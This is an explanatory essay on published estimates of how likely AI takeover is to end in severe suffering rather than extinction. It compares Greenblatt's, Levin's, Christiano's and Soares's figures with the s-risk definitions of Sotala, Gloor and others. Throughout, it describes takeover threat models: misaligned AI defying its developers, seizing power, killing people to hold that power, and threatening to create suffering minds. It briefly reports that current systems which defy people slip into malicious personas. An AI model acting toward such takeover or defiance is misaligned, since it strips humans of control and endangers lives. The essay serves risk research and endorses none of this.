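# Published estimates of the probability of suffering outcomes relative to extinction after AI takeover

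## What is being compared with extinction?

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which misaligned AI systems gain effectively all power over the world, against their developers' intentions. Most writing about what would follow concerns human extinction. A smaller body of work considers takeovers that end in severe suffering, either for surviving humans or for new minds that the AI systems create. Suffering-risk researchers, longtermist organisations (groups that give great weight to the distant future), AI safety researchers and forecasters have published a few estimates of how likely such futures are. The estimates cover different events, are based on different assumptions about what has already happened and use different time horizons, so percentages that appear comparable often are not.

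### Outcomes after a takeover

*Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gives one of the more exact definitions of takeover. The AIs must go egregiously against their developer's intentions, no other human group may control them, and they must seize effectively all power. It would not count as a takeover if the AIs acquired that power through deals with humans that they largely kept, or if digital successors of humans, such as emulated minds, held an appreciable share of it.

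After an AI takeover, humans might go extinct. They might survive under neglect, with no power and an AI that neither cares for them nor sets out to harm them. The AI might treat them well. Or the future might be a torment-level outcome, with so much severe suffering that those in it, or an impartial judge, would prefer extinction. Neglect would probably not last under an AI with no motive at all to keep humans alive. Redwood Research argues that such an AI would end up killing humans, most likely as a byproduct of industrial expansion, so lasting survival requires at least a small motive to spare them.

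Some lists of AI catastrophes have no separate category for suffering. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) divides existential catastrophe into recoverable disruption or catastrophe, irreversible collapse of civilisation, permanent disempowerment and extinction. A world of captive, suffering humans would presumably count as disempowerment, as would one where humans live comfortably but decide nothing. The popular shorthand "p(doom)", a person's best guess at the probability that AI causes a catastrophe of this kind, is even less precise. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out that some people use it to mean only extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation.

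Extinction and suffering can also occur together. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) contrasts extinction, which ends experience, with risks that fill the future with terrible suffering. This contrast holds only if nothing capable of suffering exists after humans die out. An AI could kill everyone and then run conscious simulations for its own purposes. The LessWrong entry *Risks of astronomical suffering* includes a similar case in its two-by-two table of outcomes, in which a misaligned AI wipes out humanity and then simulates many suffering alien civilisations. A footnote in *S-risks*, a profile from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, notes that animals and digital minds could also suffer after human extinction.

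How an estimate defines death also matters. The Redwood Research essay defines extinction as the death of every human within 300 years of the takeover and because of it. Its definition of death includes changes that an AI makes to people without their informed consent, such as rewiring everyone's brain to approve of the AI, if those people would consider the change at least as bad as death. The essay's fatality figures therefore include some fates worse than death. They don't cover human-like minds that the AI creates later with no real connection to anyone now alive, however badly those minds fare.

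### Definitions of s-risk

The largest suffering outcomes are usually called "suffering risks", or s-risks. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016) credits Brian Tomasik with essentially coining the term in a 2013 essay. Most people still repeat the definition in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017), which describes an s-risk as a risk whose adverse outcome would bring about severe suffering on an astronomical scale, vastly exceeding all suffering on Earth so far. Sotala and Gloor start from the common view that some fates are worse than death, and reason that this can be true of a civilisation as well as a person. They therefore place a "hellish" level of severity above the "terminal" one, and argue that such outcomes are comparable to extinction in probability as well as in severity.

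They then separate three types of outcome, using a deliberately crude calculus that scores a mostly happy life +1, a life that never exists 0 and a mostly unhappy life −1. In a *net suffering outcome*, unhappy lives outnumber happy ones at some point, though the world might later recover. In a *pan-generational net suffering outcome*, unhappy lives outnumber happy ones across everyone who will ever live. In an *astronomical suffering outcome*, some fraction of the population suffers hellishly, and the population is so large that this fraction's suffering far exceeds all the suffering in Earth's history. This can happen even if most lives are happy. A future can belong to more than one type.

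The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works mainly on s-risks, later changed its definition of them, and its 2016 essay now has the new wording. The new definition covers risks of events that bring about suffering in "cosmically significant amounts", where "significant" means significant relative to expected future suffering. DiGiovanni explains in *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* that this expected amount is a probability-weighted average over possible futures and includes only suffering that Earth-originating life might have some control over.

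Gloor has given two reasons for the change. Under the old wording an event could be an s-risk without being a sensible practical priority even for people who care most about suffering, and this made s-risks in general look unimportant. The old wording also seemed to cover a galaxy-wide utopia in which people have headaches now and then. To call that an s-risk suggests that someone ought to prevent the whole utopia, which he and his colleagues never meant, and readers had told them over the years that it was off-putting. (Strictly, the word "severe" in the 2017 definition should already have excluded headaches.)

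The revision makes sense as a guide to priorities, but it complicates probability estimates because whether an event counts now depends on how much suffering the forecaster already expects. A forecaster who expects a great deal will require more suffering before counting an event than one who expects less. Two forecasters could therefore assign the same chance to every possible future and still report different chances of "an s-risk" if they disagree about how much suffering those futures hold.

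A third usage compares outcomes directly with extinction instead of with past or expected suffering. 80,000 Hours notes that definitions of s-risks vary, but that people who discuss them often mean outcomes worse than human extinction. Its guess that s-risks are much less likely than extinction applies to this narrower reading. On the broad reading, 80,000 Hours considers some future suffering very likely, potentially far more than Earth has seen, simply because there may be so many more individuals. Yudkowsky (2017), in *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, gives a more exact baseline, defining "hyperexistential risk" as any AI whose outcome is worse than quickly killing everyone and filling the universe with paperclips.

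The differences between the definitions are easiest to see in one imagined future. The Center on Long-Term Risk describes an event that creates 10^25 unhappy beings in a future that already contains 10^35 happy ones, or one unhappy being for every ten billion happy ones. The comparison here assumes that the unhappy beings suffer severely and that the two numbers cover everyone who will ever live.

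| Definition | Does this future count? |
|---|---|
| Astronomical suffering outcome (Sotala and Gloor) | Yes, since 10^25 severely suffering beings far exceed anything in Earth's history |
| Net suffering outcome (Sotala and Gloor) | No, unless the unhappy beings are a majority at some moment |
| Pan-generational net suffering outcome (Sotala and Gloor) | No |
| Significant relative to expected future suffering (Center on Long-Term Risk) | Only if the forecaster does not already expect far more suffering than this |
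| Worse than extinction (80,000 Hours) | No on most views; yes if no amount of happiness can make up for extreme suffering |

The Center's essay calls this future an s-risk without qualification. That is right under the older definition, but under the revised one it also requires assuming that the average amount of suffering over all futures is low enough for the event to be significant by comparison. If the average were 10^20 suffering beings, the event would far exceed it, but if the average were 10^30, the event would add only a thousandth of one percent. This future also weakens the LessWrong entry's suggestion that arguably all s-risks are fates worse than death on an astronomical scale, which is much less plausible here than for a universe filled with agony.

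The last row of the table depends on ethics more than on forecasting. In *S-risks* (2017), a talk published by the Center on Long-Term Risk, Max Daniel imagined a universe one quarter full of suffering and three quarters full of happiness. Some people would say humanity had fulfilled its potential, because they think the happiness outweighs the suffering. Others would prefer an empty universe. The two groups could agree on what such a future would contain and how likely it is, but still disagree about whether to include it in an estimate of outcomes worse than extinction.

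A torment-level outcome can also fall short of being an s-risk. Suppose a takeover leaves a million humans in constant agony for ten years before they die, and the AI never creates another mind. Nearly everyone would call this worse than a quick extinction, so it is a torment-level outcome, but the amount of suffering is far from astronomical. *A typology of s-risks* (Baumann, 2018) excludes even present-day factory farming, because an s-risk would have to exceed current suffering by several orders of magnitude. Estimates of s-risk and estimates of what might happen to people now alive can therefore be about almost entirely different futures.

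### Routes to suffering

In the value-driven route, a takeover could lead to suffering because the AI's own goals concern humans, minds or suffering. Those goals need not be sadistic. In a near miss, they come close to human values but differ in a way that produces suffering. Sotala and Gloor suggest that a flawed process for learning human values might give too much weight to attitudes like those of the Victorians who opposed anaesthesia in childbirth because they feared it caused improper dreams. DiGiovanni mentions an AI that cares about sentient minds but has a mistaken conception of happiness, and so tries to create as many suffering minds as it can. In a sign flip, an error makes the AI pursue the opposite of its intended values.

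On the instrumental route, the AI is indifferent to suffering but causes it as a means to some other goal. It might build worker programs that learn from something like pain, as animals do. It might also run simulations detailed enough to contain conscious beings, either to study human psychology or to estimate what alien civilisations it is likely to meet. This could happen even if the AI's goals have nothing to do with minds, for example if its only goal is to make paperclips.

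Suffering could also result from interactions between agents. Daniel's talk illustrates this with a story from the television series *Black Mirror*. A technician named Matt wants Greta, an uploaded human mind, to run her owner's smart home, and she refuses. He speeds up time for her, so she endures months of solitary confinement while he waits a few seconds. Matt makes Greta suffer only to get her to obey. Similarly, an AI in conflict with a rival that cares about suffering might threaten to create vast numbers of suffering minds unless the rival concedes.

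Researchers classify such threats differently. Baumann divides s-risks into incidental ones (side effects of pursuing some other goal), agential ones (harm that an agent actively wants to cause) and natural ones (suffering that involves no powerful agent, as with wild animals). He classes threats as agential, along with sadism and revenge. The Center on Long-Term Risk distinguishes "strategic" reasons for suffering from instrumental ones. Sotala and Gloor list extortion alongside scientific simulations under "mind crime".

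Threats count as instrumental here because the estimates differ mostly over what an AI would have to want before it caused great suffering, and an AI that makes threats wants concessions and need not want suffering. If it carries out a failed threat to make later ones credible, the suffering is still a means. An AI that punishes its enemies because it values their punishment is on the value-driven route, even if the two cases look alike from outside. Unlike worker programs and simulations, threats require a second party who minds the suffering and has something to give up, so they matter most in multipolar outcomes, where several powerful AI systems hold power at once. Under this classification, a figure for "agential" s-risks in Baumann's sense combines the two routes and does not give the value-driven share separately.

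### Conditional and unconditional figures

A conditional probability is the chance of an outcome given that something else has happened, usually a takeover in this subject. An unconditional probability is the chance of the outcome without that assumption. Redwood Research's figures for deaths are conditional on takeover, whereas a p(doom) is normally unconditional.

The following numbers are invented and estimate nothing. Suppose there is a 20% chance of an AI takeover. Given a takeover, suppose there is a 50% chance of extinction and a 1% chance of a torment-level outcome. Multiplying gives the unconditional figures:

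- extinction through takeover: 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.10, or 10%
- torment through takeover: 0.20 × 0.01 = 0.002, or 0.2%

The ratio to extinction is the probability of the suffering outcome divided by the probability of extinction under the same condition. If both figures are conditional on takeover, the ratio is 0.01 / 0.50 = 0.02, or one to fifty. If both are unconditional, it is 0.002 / 0.10 = 0.02. The probability of takeover is a factor in both unconditional figures and cancels, so people who disagree about how likely takeover is can still agree on the ratio.

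The probability of takeover does not cancel if one figure is conditional on takeover and the other is not. Someone who divides one author's conditional 1% for torment by another's unconditional 10% for extinction gets a ratio of 0.1, which is five times too high. Dividing the unconditional 0.2% for torment by the conditional 50% for extinction gives 0.004, which is five times too low. The ratio is always off by a factor of one divided by the probability of takeover, so the error grows as takeover becomes less likely. At a 5% chance of takeover, the ratio would be off by a factor of twenty. Using p(doom) as the denominator can cause a less obvious error. Someone who counts any takeover as doom, and expects doom from no other cause, has a p(doom) of 20% in this example. Dividing 0.2% by 20% gives 0.01, half the true ratio of 0.02.

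Extinction and torment can overlap. If 0.6 of the 1 percentage point of torment consists of futures where the AI has killed all humans and then created suffering minds, the chance of extinction or torment, given takeover, is 50.4% rather than 51%. The ratio of torment to extinction stays at 0.02, since the 50% chance of extinction already includes those futures. But a human who survived the takeover would face a torment-level future with a probability of 0.4 / 50, or 0.8%, so an estimate that covers only survivors would be 0.8%.

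The two outcomes in a single ratio can also have different time horizons. Redwood Research counts extinction only if it happens within 300 years of the takeover, but a future with 10^25 suffering minds would probably require settling space and might take far longer to arise.

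## If misaligned AI takes over, how likely are extinction, survival and worse?

In a 2025 essay for Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt guesses that, given an AI takeover, literal human extinction is about 25% likely and about 50% of people now alive would die in expectation. He shows most of his reasoning for the extinction estimate. The 50% figure is an average over possible futures, so it would be the same whether half of humanity were certain to die or there were an even chance of everyone or nobody dying.

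Greenblatt calls the essay low-effort notes on a speculative topic and doubts that the answer matters much, since humans lose power over the future either way. The probability of extinction matters more when it is the denominator of a ratio. If a torment-level outcome had a 1% chance given takeover (an invented figure), it would be one twenty-fifth as likely as extinction using Greenblatt's estimate of 25%, but one ninetieth as likely using an estimate of 90%.

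### Three causes of death

Greenblatt considers three ways a takeover might kill people. The AI's industrial expansion could make Earth uninhabitable, for instance by boiling the oceans. The AI could actively want to kill people, or to do something to them that amounts to killing. Or it could kill them because that helps it win or keep power.

Industrial expansion accounts for most of the extinction risk, since it would kill everyone if the AI had no motive to spare them. But keeping humans alive would probably delay the expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year, so the AI would lose well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach. Keeping people only as uploads, meaning digitised brains that run on computers, might reduce the loss to nearer a trillionth. A very small motive could therefore be enough for the AI to spare people.

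The AI might be motivated to preserve humans because it cares slightly about them, or because other powerful beings do and would reward it for preserving them. These beings might be aliens that the AI meets later, or partners in "acausal trade", where agents who can never communicate each act on a prediction of what the other would do in return. Greenblatt puts the chance of at least a small motive, from any source, at about 85%.

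Even then, people might die. An impatient AI might find a month's delay too expensive. Several AIs might be racing one another to expand, with no way to agree on slowing down. Or the AI might never get round to it, since human organisations are notoriously bad at looking after tiny priorities and an AI might be too. Greenblatt gives these obstacles about a 20% chance of defeating a small motive. He also sees a 30% chance that the motive is large, which would probably overwhelm the obstacles, and so he lowers the 20% to about 15%. The multiplication runs as follows:

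- a small motive exists and suffices: 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68, which he rounds to 70%
- the same, allowing for large motives: 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.72

Some AIs might not want to expand quickly, which raises the odds of survival a little further. That leaves about a 25% chance that industrial expansion kills a high fraction of humanity, including a 15% chance of extinction. Greenblatt doesn't derive the 15%, but it happens to equal the chance that the AI has no motive to spare humans, the case in which he expects everyone to die.

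He gives an 8% chance that active motives to kill lead to many deaths and a 4% chance that they lead to extinction. He thinks deaths from the takeover itself are harder to estimate and could include most people or almost no one. A weaker AI would have more reason to kill, because it would find humans harder to control. He guesses that, if industrial expansion has not already caused extinction, the takeover kills 25% of people in expectation, with a 5% chance that it kills everyone.

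The three extinction figures add up to 15 + 4 + 5 = 24%, or about 25%. This is slightly too high, because the 5% applies only if someone survives the expansion. Treating the causes as independent gives 1 − (0.85 × 0.96 × 0.95) = 22%, but the difference hardly matters for guesses this rough.

Greenblatt assumes that about 35% of people die in futures without extinction, so total expected deaths are 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 = 0.51 of the population. He does not show where the 35% comes from, but it roughly follows from his other numbers. Industrial expansion contributes about 14 percentage points of expected deaths outside extinction. Dividing that by the 85% of futures in which it doesn't kill everyone gives about 16%. The takeover itself contributes about 21%, excluding the cases in which it causes extinction. Allowing for overlap, these combine to about 34%, and active motives add slightly more.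 He has since said that he imagines most of the deaths happening within a few years of takeover, though complete extinction could take considerably longer.

In a later comment under the Redwood Research essay, Greenblatt raised the chance that industrial expansion kills more than half of humanity, or does something about as bad to them, from 25% to about 35%. He put the chance of something "effectively like extinction" at 25%. If that figure also refers to industrial expansion alone, for which he had said 15%, and the estimates for the other two causes stay the same, the overall chance of extinction given takeover rises to about 32%.

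### Fates worse than death in these figures

Greenblatt's definition of death covers unwanted changes to people's minds. It also covers uploading someone who would object on reflection, including someone who objects because they strongly dislike what happens to them afterwards. An upload in torment would thus count as a fatality. A footnote in the Redwood Research essay adds that living people could also meet fates that are not death but are just as bad or worse. Someone the AI tortured without altering their mind would presumably count as a survivor. Torment can therefore fall on either side of the 50% line, and Greenblatt gives no probability for it on either side.

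His discussion of active motives is the most relevant here. An AI might pick up goals about humans because humans are so prominent in its training, and he thinks this could produce a somewhat net negative universe, though probably much less bad than one optimised for suffering. An AI might also harm humans to carry out a threat, either its own or one made by another system that pays it, and he thinks this would likely lead to outcomes worse than death. He considers active motives unlikely overall, and suggests that an AI would, on reflection, probably endorse something less specific than a concern with the condition of the people who happen to be alive.

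His 8% is the chance that active motives cause many deaths. Nearly all of that could be killing without torment, so the figure is not an estimate of torment. It is not an upper limit on torment either, because it omits people who suffer without meeting his definition of death and any new minds that the AI creates later. Both problems also apply to the 4% for extinction from the same motives.

### Would caring slightly be enough?

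Greenblatt's result depends heavily on the 85%. One reader on the Redwood Research site accepted the argument's general structure but put at most 10–15% on the AI having even a small motive to keep humans alive. The reader gave about 1% to preferences from training, 1% to trade with humans in other branches of the universe who had solved alignment, and 5–10% to dealings with aliens. Replacing the 85% with 15%, and changing nothing else, gives 0.15 × 0.85 ≈ 0.13. Industrial expansion would then kill a high fraction of humanity in nearly nine out of ten takeovers, unless the AI did not want to expand quickly.

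Much of the argument in the comments is about what "slight" caring would mean. One commenter pointed out that a billionth of the reachable universe could still be a galaxy, with a hundred billion stars that the AI could use for something else. Someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at five cents spends the whole fruit budget on peaches, rather than 1% of it on apples. Similarly, an AI that would rather have humans around, other things being equal, might always find a better use for the galaxy.

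Greenblatt replied that he would not call that slight caring. By slight caring he means a willingness to give up a billionth or a trillionth of one's resources even after learning how much those resources could achieve. He said humans often behave like this, and that even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. The commenter found this plausible for humans but not for AIs trained by reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards. Greenblatt accepts that an AI concerned only with the final arrangement of matter would have no special reason to keep humans, but he doesn't find it obvious that advanced AIs will be like that. His definition answers the peaches and apples example, but the disagreement then becomes how often training produces that kind of caring.

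Another commenter doubted that either intrinsic caring or trade would motivate the AI to keep humans alive. The AI might care equally about so many other things that honouring them all would take too many resources. Some buyers in a trade might prefer humans in permanent stasis, or want them only as curiosities, so the commenter put the chance that trade would leave humans straightforwardly alive below 10%. Greenblatt estimated in reply a roughly 35% chance that the AI would intrinsically care enough about humans to use one ten-billionth of resources on them. He gave about a 75% chance that trade would provide a sufficient incentive, if the AI cares about acausal trade and nobody else offers more for a different outcome. He would be surprised if the highest bidder wanted something nearly as bad for humans as killing them.

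If those two chances were independent, the chance of at least one would be 1 − (0.65 × 0.25) = 84%, close to the original 85%. But Greenblatt agreed that evidence against natural kindness would lower both, so they aren't independent. The 75% also holds only if the AI cares about acausal trade, and he gives no probability for that. Both points suggest a figure below 84%, which fits his more pessimistic later view.

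Commenters also objected to the low estimate of deaths from the takeover itself. One argued that coup leaders spare the population because they want people to rule over, whereas an AI would gain little from human subjects and would remove an intelligent adversary by killing them. Another suggested that an AI with enough robots might start a nuclear war. Greenblatt thinks a large nuclear exchange would probably kill less than a quarter of humanity. He also thinks that avoiding bloodshed can be the best strategy for an AI gaining power gradually, since mass killing would provoke a stronger response. He concedes that if there are many rogue AIs in different situations, it is more likely that at least one would benefit from mass death.

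### Soares on distorted preferences

Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Eliezer Yudkowsky, accepts that an AI might have weak preferences about humans, but doubts these preferences would do existing people much good. The AI's other preferences would probably distort them, and the people now alive would probably not be the best way to satisfy whatever remained of them. If they were, he expects the outcome would still be bad. He considers the sale of human backups to aliens too specific a scenario to deserve more than half the probability, and notes that most versions of it would involve something most people would call death.

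*Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, makes the fuller case through an analogy with conservation. People who want to preserve nature would probably remove some of its horrors if they could, such as parasites that eat their hosts alive. An AI that wanted to preserve humans would probably want to change some things too.

Even an AI with an undistorted wish for "free people getting what they want" could fulfil it in very different ways. It might grant every wish until somebody wished for humanity's destruction. It might satisfy people's spite and vengefulness along with their kindness, and fill their small world with pain. Or it might digitise everyone and leave them alone in a simulation, where whoever first learned to control the environment would rule as dictator until the stars died out. Yudkowsky and Soares offer these as examples, not predictions,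 and expect that events would never start down this path.

A few of these futures might be torment-level outcomes, and they arise because the AI cares about humans a little. Raising Greenblatt's 85% therefore lowers the chance of extinction without lowering the chance of severe suffering by the same amount, and may even raise the chance of severe suffering. It is hard to say how far Soares himself would go. In a 2023 exchange with Paul Christiano, formerly head of alignment at OpenAI, he said the discussion had moved him somewhat towards thinking that a misaligned AI might keep existing humans and warp them in some direction it preferred. He wrote that the argument plausibly supported a chance of at least 1 in 1,000. This is a lower bound for outcomes that need not involve suffering, so it is not an estimate of the chance of torment.

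In that exchange, Christiano reasoned from humans, the one intelligent species available for study. He argued that humans would collectively give far more than a millionth of their resources to protecting the preferences of weaker agents, and that nobody has explained why AIs should be a million times less kind. Training even puts some of the same pressures toward kindness on AIs, because developers reward them for being helpful and train them to imitate people. Soares replied that there are many ways to satisfy a weaker agent's preferences and that most of them would be disastrous by humans' own standards. Christiano thought this overstated the difficulty, because a person who tries to help some creatures and sees that they hate the proposed help will usually try something else.

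### Levin's two peaks

John Clark Levin, who wrote a response to Greenblatt in 2026, finds it odd to expect a takeover that kills around half of humanity. He thinks that superintelligence would probably cause either relatively few deaths or outright extinction. His estimates cover all the ways in which superintelligence might turn out, without assuming a takeover:

- 29% for extinction, or for a tiny remnant of humans in zoo-like conditions
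- 8% for the death of more than 1% but less than 99% of humanity
- 63% for the death of less than 1%

Given takeover, he expects about 89% of people to die. He doesn't show how he gets this figure, but it follows if takeover happens in exactly the 29% and 8% of cases, and if half of humanity dies on average in the second group: (29 + 4) / 37 = 0.89. On this reading, none of the low-fatality peak involves takeover, and the chance of extinction or a tiny remnant given takeover is 29 / 37, or about 78%. If instead 10 of the 63 percentage points in that peak were nearly bloodless takeovers, expected deaths given takeover would fall to about 70%.

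Levin gives several reasons for expecting so few intermediate outcomes. He argues that people who saw the oceans about to boil would fight back, so either they would stop the AI early or it would have to destroy them as a threat. He compares human defences to hospitals in a pandemic, which keep deaths down until they are overwhelmed, after which deaths rise sharply. He also points to airliner crashes. Most accidents kill no one, and roughly half of the fatal ones kill everyone aboard. Only a small minority of fatal accidents kill something like 35% or 50% of the passengers, because few combinations of speed and angle produce forces that about half the people can survive. Levin rightly calls the airliner comparison loose, since it shows that some destructive processes have few middling results but not that takeover is one of them.

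This criticism applies less to Greenblatt's reasoning than his 50% might suggest, since a distribution with two peaks can average 50%. But he puts about 10 percentage points on industrial expansion killing a high fraction of people and leaving survivors, a kind of future Levin considers nearly impossible to sustain.

Levin also doubts that a rogue AI would base its decisions on how many galaxies it stood to gain or lose. He argues that current systems that defy people have usually lapsed into something like a hallucinatory, psychotic or deliberately malicious persona, and that a later system could kill everyone even if doing so greatly harmed its own interests. If so, the small amount of resources needed to keep humans alive is less reassuring than Greenblatt suggests. An AI in a malicious state might also keep people alive and hurt them, but Levin doesn't estimate how likely this is. His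 29% combines extinction with zoo-like survival, so it can't be the denominator in a ratio of suffering outcomes to extinction.

### Christiano's figures and later statements

In 2023, Christiano put the total chance of AI takeover at 22%, made up of 15% for takeover by AI systems that humans build and 7% for a later takeover by AIs that those systems build. He put the chance that most humans die because of a takeover at 11%. Dividing 11% by 22% gives a 50% chance that most humans die if AI takes over, which matches what he has said elsewhere about takeovers killing billions. Most humans could die without humanity going extinct, so this 50% is not directly comparable to Greenblatt's 25%. Christiano asked readers to treat his numbers as having half a significant figure, and said he might answer 33% one day and 66% the next.

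He gave a further 9% chance that most humans die for other reasons around the arrival of powerful AI, such as a more destructive war. Dividing a suffering estimate by his 20% total for mass death, instead of the 11% for deaths from takeover, would therefore include deaths that takeover didn't cause.

In more recent statements, Christiano is much more alarmed about takeover but does not revise the split. When he joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, he wrote that without more robust alignment he expects humanity to lose control of superintelligence permanently, and that if this happens "most people could die", according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) quotes him on a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term. A higher chance of takeover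 does not by itself change the ratio of torment to extinction. In the same Semafor report, the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton calls a 10% risk of human extinction a not unreasonable estimate, but that figure does not assume a takeover.

In 2026, Greenblatt's colleague Buck Shlegeris put the chance of AI takeover within ten years at about 35% and said that he mostly agrees with Greenblatt about what would follow. Multiplying this by the Redwood estimate of a 25% chance of extinction given takeover gives a roughly 9% chance of a takeover in that period that leads to extinction, although the extinction could come up to 300 years later.

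In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023), Freitas-Groff tried to avoid intuitions of this kind by starting from reference classes, which are sets of past events that resemble the arrival of superhuman AI. He used the results as priors, or starting points to be adjusted further. The average chance of human extinction from AI by 2070 was between about 0.03% and 4%, depending on how he combined the classes. The average chance of AI controlling the resources that humans now hold was between about 16% and 26%.

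One class consists of inventions that once seemed threatening. None has caused extinction, but the record is short, so Freitas-Groff applied a standard statistical rule that keeps the estimate above zero. In its simplest form, the rule gives the next invention a 0.5 / (n + 1) chance of causing extinction after n threatening inventions have not, or about 4.5% after ten. His weighted average for this class was 3.9%. Another class consists of species that faced the arrival of a far more intelligent one, usually humans. The weighted average for extinction in this class was 6.7%, with a maximum of 67%. Established extinction threats such as asteroids and supernovae gave about 0.005%.

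Dividing the 4% by the 26% does not give the chance of extinction given takeover, because the 26% is an expected share of resources, not the probability of an event, and it includes cases where AI control benefits humans. The study does support the more general expectation that loss of control is considerably more likely than extinction, but it does not measure how well the survivors live. Domesticated animals, for example, enter the calculation as biomass that humans have captured, so the result would be the same whether the animals were content or in agony.

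### Life for the survivors

All of these estimates leave room for people who outlive a takeover, and the authors imagine quite different lives for them.

| Author | Estimate and condition | Life for survivors |
|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt (2025) | 25% extinction within 300 years, given takeover | Powerless, perhaps in shelters or as uploads, possibly with ample resources later |
| Levin (2026) | About 78% extinction or a tiny remnant, given takeover (derived) | Zoo-like conditions for the remnant |
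| Soares | Expects death, gives no split | Zoo animals at best, perhaps altered to suit the AI |
| Christiano (2023) | 50% that most humans die, given takeover (derived) | No control over the future, though not necessarily a terrible life |

The philosopher William MacAskill is more optimistic than any of them. In 2026 he put the chance that humanity survives past 2100 if AI disempowers it at more than 50%, and perhaps 80% or more. He thinks people would feel fairly content in most such scenarios. Disempowerment is broader than takeover in Greenblatt's sense, since humans might hand over power willingly, which may explain some of his optimism.

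In Greenblatt's account, survivors could have a hard time at first, because an AI with a small motive to keep people alive might still destroy the biosphere and house them in shelters. In the longer run, he argued in the comments, giving humans a whole star would take a negligible share of the AI's resources. He expects that whoever wants humans alive would mostly want humans' wishes fulfilled in a recognisable form. A commenter thought humans were more likely to be kept in a comfortable zoo that also served its owners' purposes.

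None of the authors gives a probability for neglect, but Greenblatt's guesses suggest a very rough upper limit of about 45% of takeovers. Asked how much of the motive to spare humans comes from trade and how much from the AI's own concern, he guessed 60% and 40%, with an explicit "Idk". If that split applies to the 75% of takeovers without extinction, humans survive mainly because of trade in about 45% of takeovers and mainly because the AI cares in about 30%. The trade cases are the closest to neglect in his scheme because the AI itself is indifferent, but the people or aliens trading with it might insist on good treatment.

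Christiano's 50% prompted a similar question in 2023. A commenter asked why an AI that can devote a trillionth of its resources to protecting weak agents could not also devote a trillionth to enjoying its enemies' suffering, or its own power over others. The commenter thought they might prefer a quick death, and worried that readers would imagine the half of futures in which humans survive as small utopias. Christiano replied, without giving a probability, that training gives an AI little to gain from spite, and that he was not sure severe suffering on a large scale is more likely after a misaligned takeover than otherwise.

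*Quick polls on AGI doom*, a small online poll from December 2025, also gives no probability for suffering outcomes. It listed a "suffering catastrophe" as the worst of its possible dooms, but asked for probabilities only of mass death, of disempowerment without mass death, and of doom overall. The median answers for the first two, given human-level AI, were both 15%, from at most a dozen respondents. Like Christiano's estimates, these are evenly split and don't show how the disempowered would be expected to live.

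## What have suffering-risk researchers estimated?

S-risk researchers have published very few numerical estimates. They mostly claim that astronomical suffering is plausible enough to take seriously, and they sometimes rank it above or below another outcome. One of the few specific numbers is for the chance of a near-utopia, which is a different event. The main judgements also don't assume that an AI takeover has happened, so dividing them by Greenblatt's 25% would not give a valid ratio to extinction.

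### The 2016 argument from many routes

In their 2016 essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, David Althaus and Lukas Gloor title the section on likelihood "Astronomical suffering as a likely outcome", but their argument there is more cautious. They grant that any one scenario, such as simulations of ancestral Earths, may be improbable. However, an AI without compassion would need only one profitable use for suffering minds, so they argue that the chance of at least one scenario occurring "may be fairly high". They add that people tend to underestimate the probability that at least one of several things will happen, and cite 1993 research in which people even judged this to be less likely than one of those things alone.

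The chance that at least one of several routes to astronomical suffering occurs depends on whether the routes share conditions. As an invented example, suppose there are ten routes, each with a 1% chance. If they are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99^10, or about 9.6%. But suppose they all depend on the same condition, which has a 2% chance of holding, and that each route then has an independent 50% chance. Each route still has a 1% chance overall, but the chance of at least one is now 0.02 × (1 − 0.5^10), or about 2%. Most of the real routes require that artificial minds can suffer, and most require expansion into space, so they are not independent. The total chance must be at least as high as that of the most likely route, but having many routes doesn't by itself make it high.

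Althaus and Gloor also cite evolution as a precedent, since it is an optimisation process with no concern for suffering and it produced vast numbers of suffering wild animals. They say this supports their worry only weakly. In a footnote, they admit that the same processes could also create unintended pleasure. The outcome would still be an s-risk, but it might not be worse than extinction.

Some prominent effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to do as much good as possible, had privately estimated that the future would contain a million times as much happiness as suffering. In their essay, Althaus and Gloor argued that this was far too high, because such an extreme ratio would need enormous evidence and there are surely possibilities nobody has thought of. They still expected more happiness than suffering, and plausibly quite a bit more, if extreme happiness and extreme suffering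 count equally.

These ratios compare average amounts across all possible futures, so they don't give the probability of an s-risk. Even a ratio of a million to one is compatible with a one-in-ten chance of astronomical suffering, provided the good futures contain enough happiness. According to another of the essay's footnotes, most of the expected happiness comes from a few unlikely futures, so the median future is less likely to be positive than the average suggests.

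The paper concludes that the probability of suffering outcomes is "significant", although difficult to assess. It argues that these outcomes are plausible, but doesn't compare their probability with that of extinction. Its conclusion covers space colonisation by humans as well as by misaligned AI.

### "Comparable" to extinction

A year later, Sotala and Gloor went further, describing s-risks in their abstract as "risks of a comparable severity and probability as risks of extinction". But most of their argument about likelihood aims to meet a lower standard, which they set in the introduction. There they write that a risk deserves work if it is severe enough, has "some reasonable probability" and could be reduced by that work.

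Sotala and Gloor begin with futures in which no superintelligence is in control. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had argued that a civilisation able to colonise space would probably also be able to give its members lives worth living. Sotala and Gloor reply that societies often fail to use such abilities. When they wrote, about 795 million people were going hungry while a third of all food was wasted. Technology also creates new suffering. Advances in seafaring, for example, made possible the transatlantic slave trade, which carried close to 12 million Africans into slavery. Competition can also produce results that nobody wants. In an economy of uploaded workers, anxious or unhappy minds might be the most productive. If such pressures push civilisation in more or less random directions, most changes will be bad for people, because a good outcome requires many things to go right at once. Sotala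 and Gloor think this suggests, but does not guarantee, that undirected development could eventually cause massive suffering.

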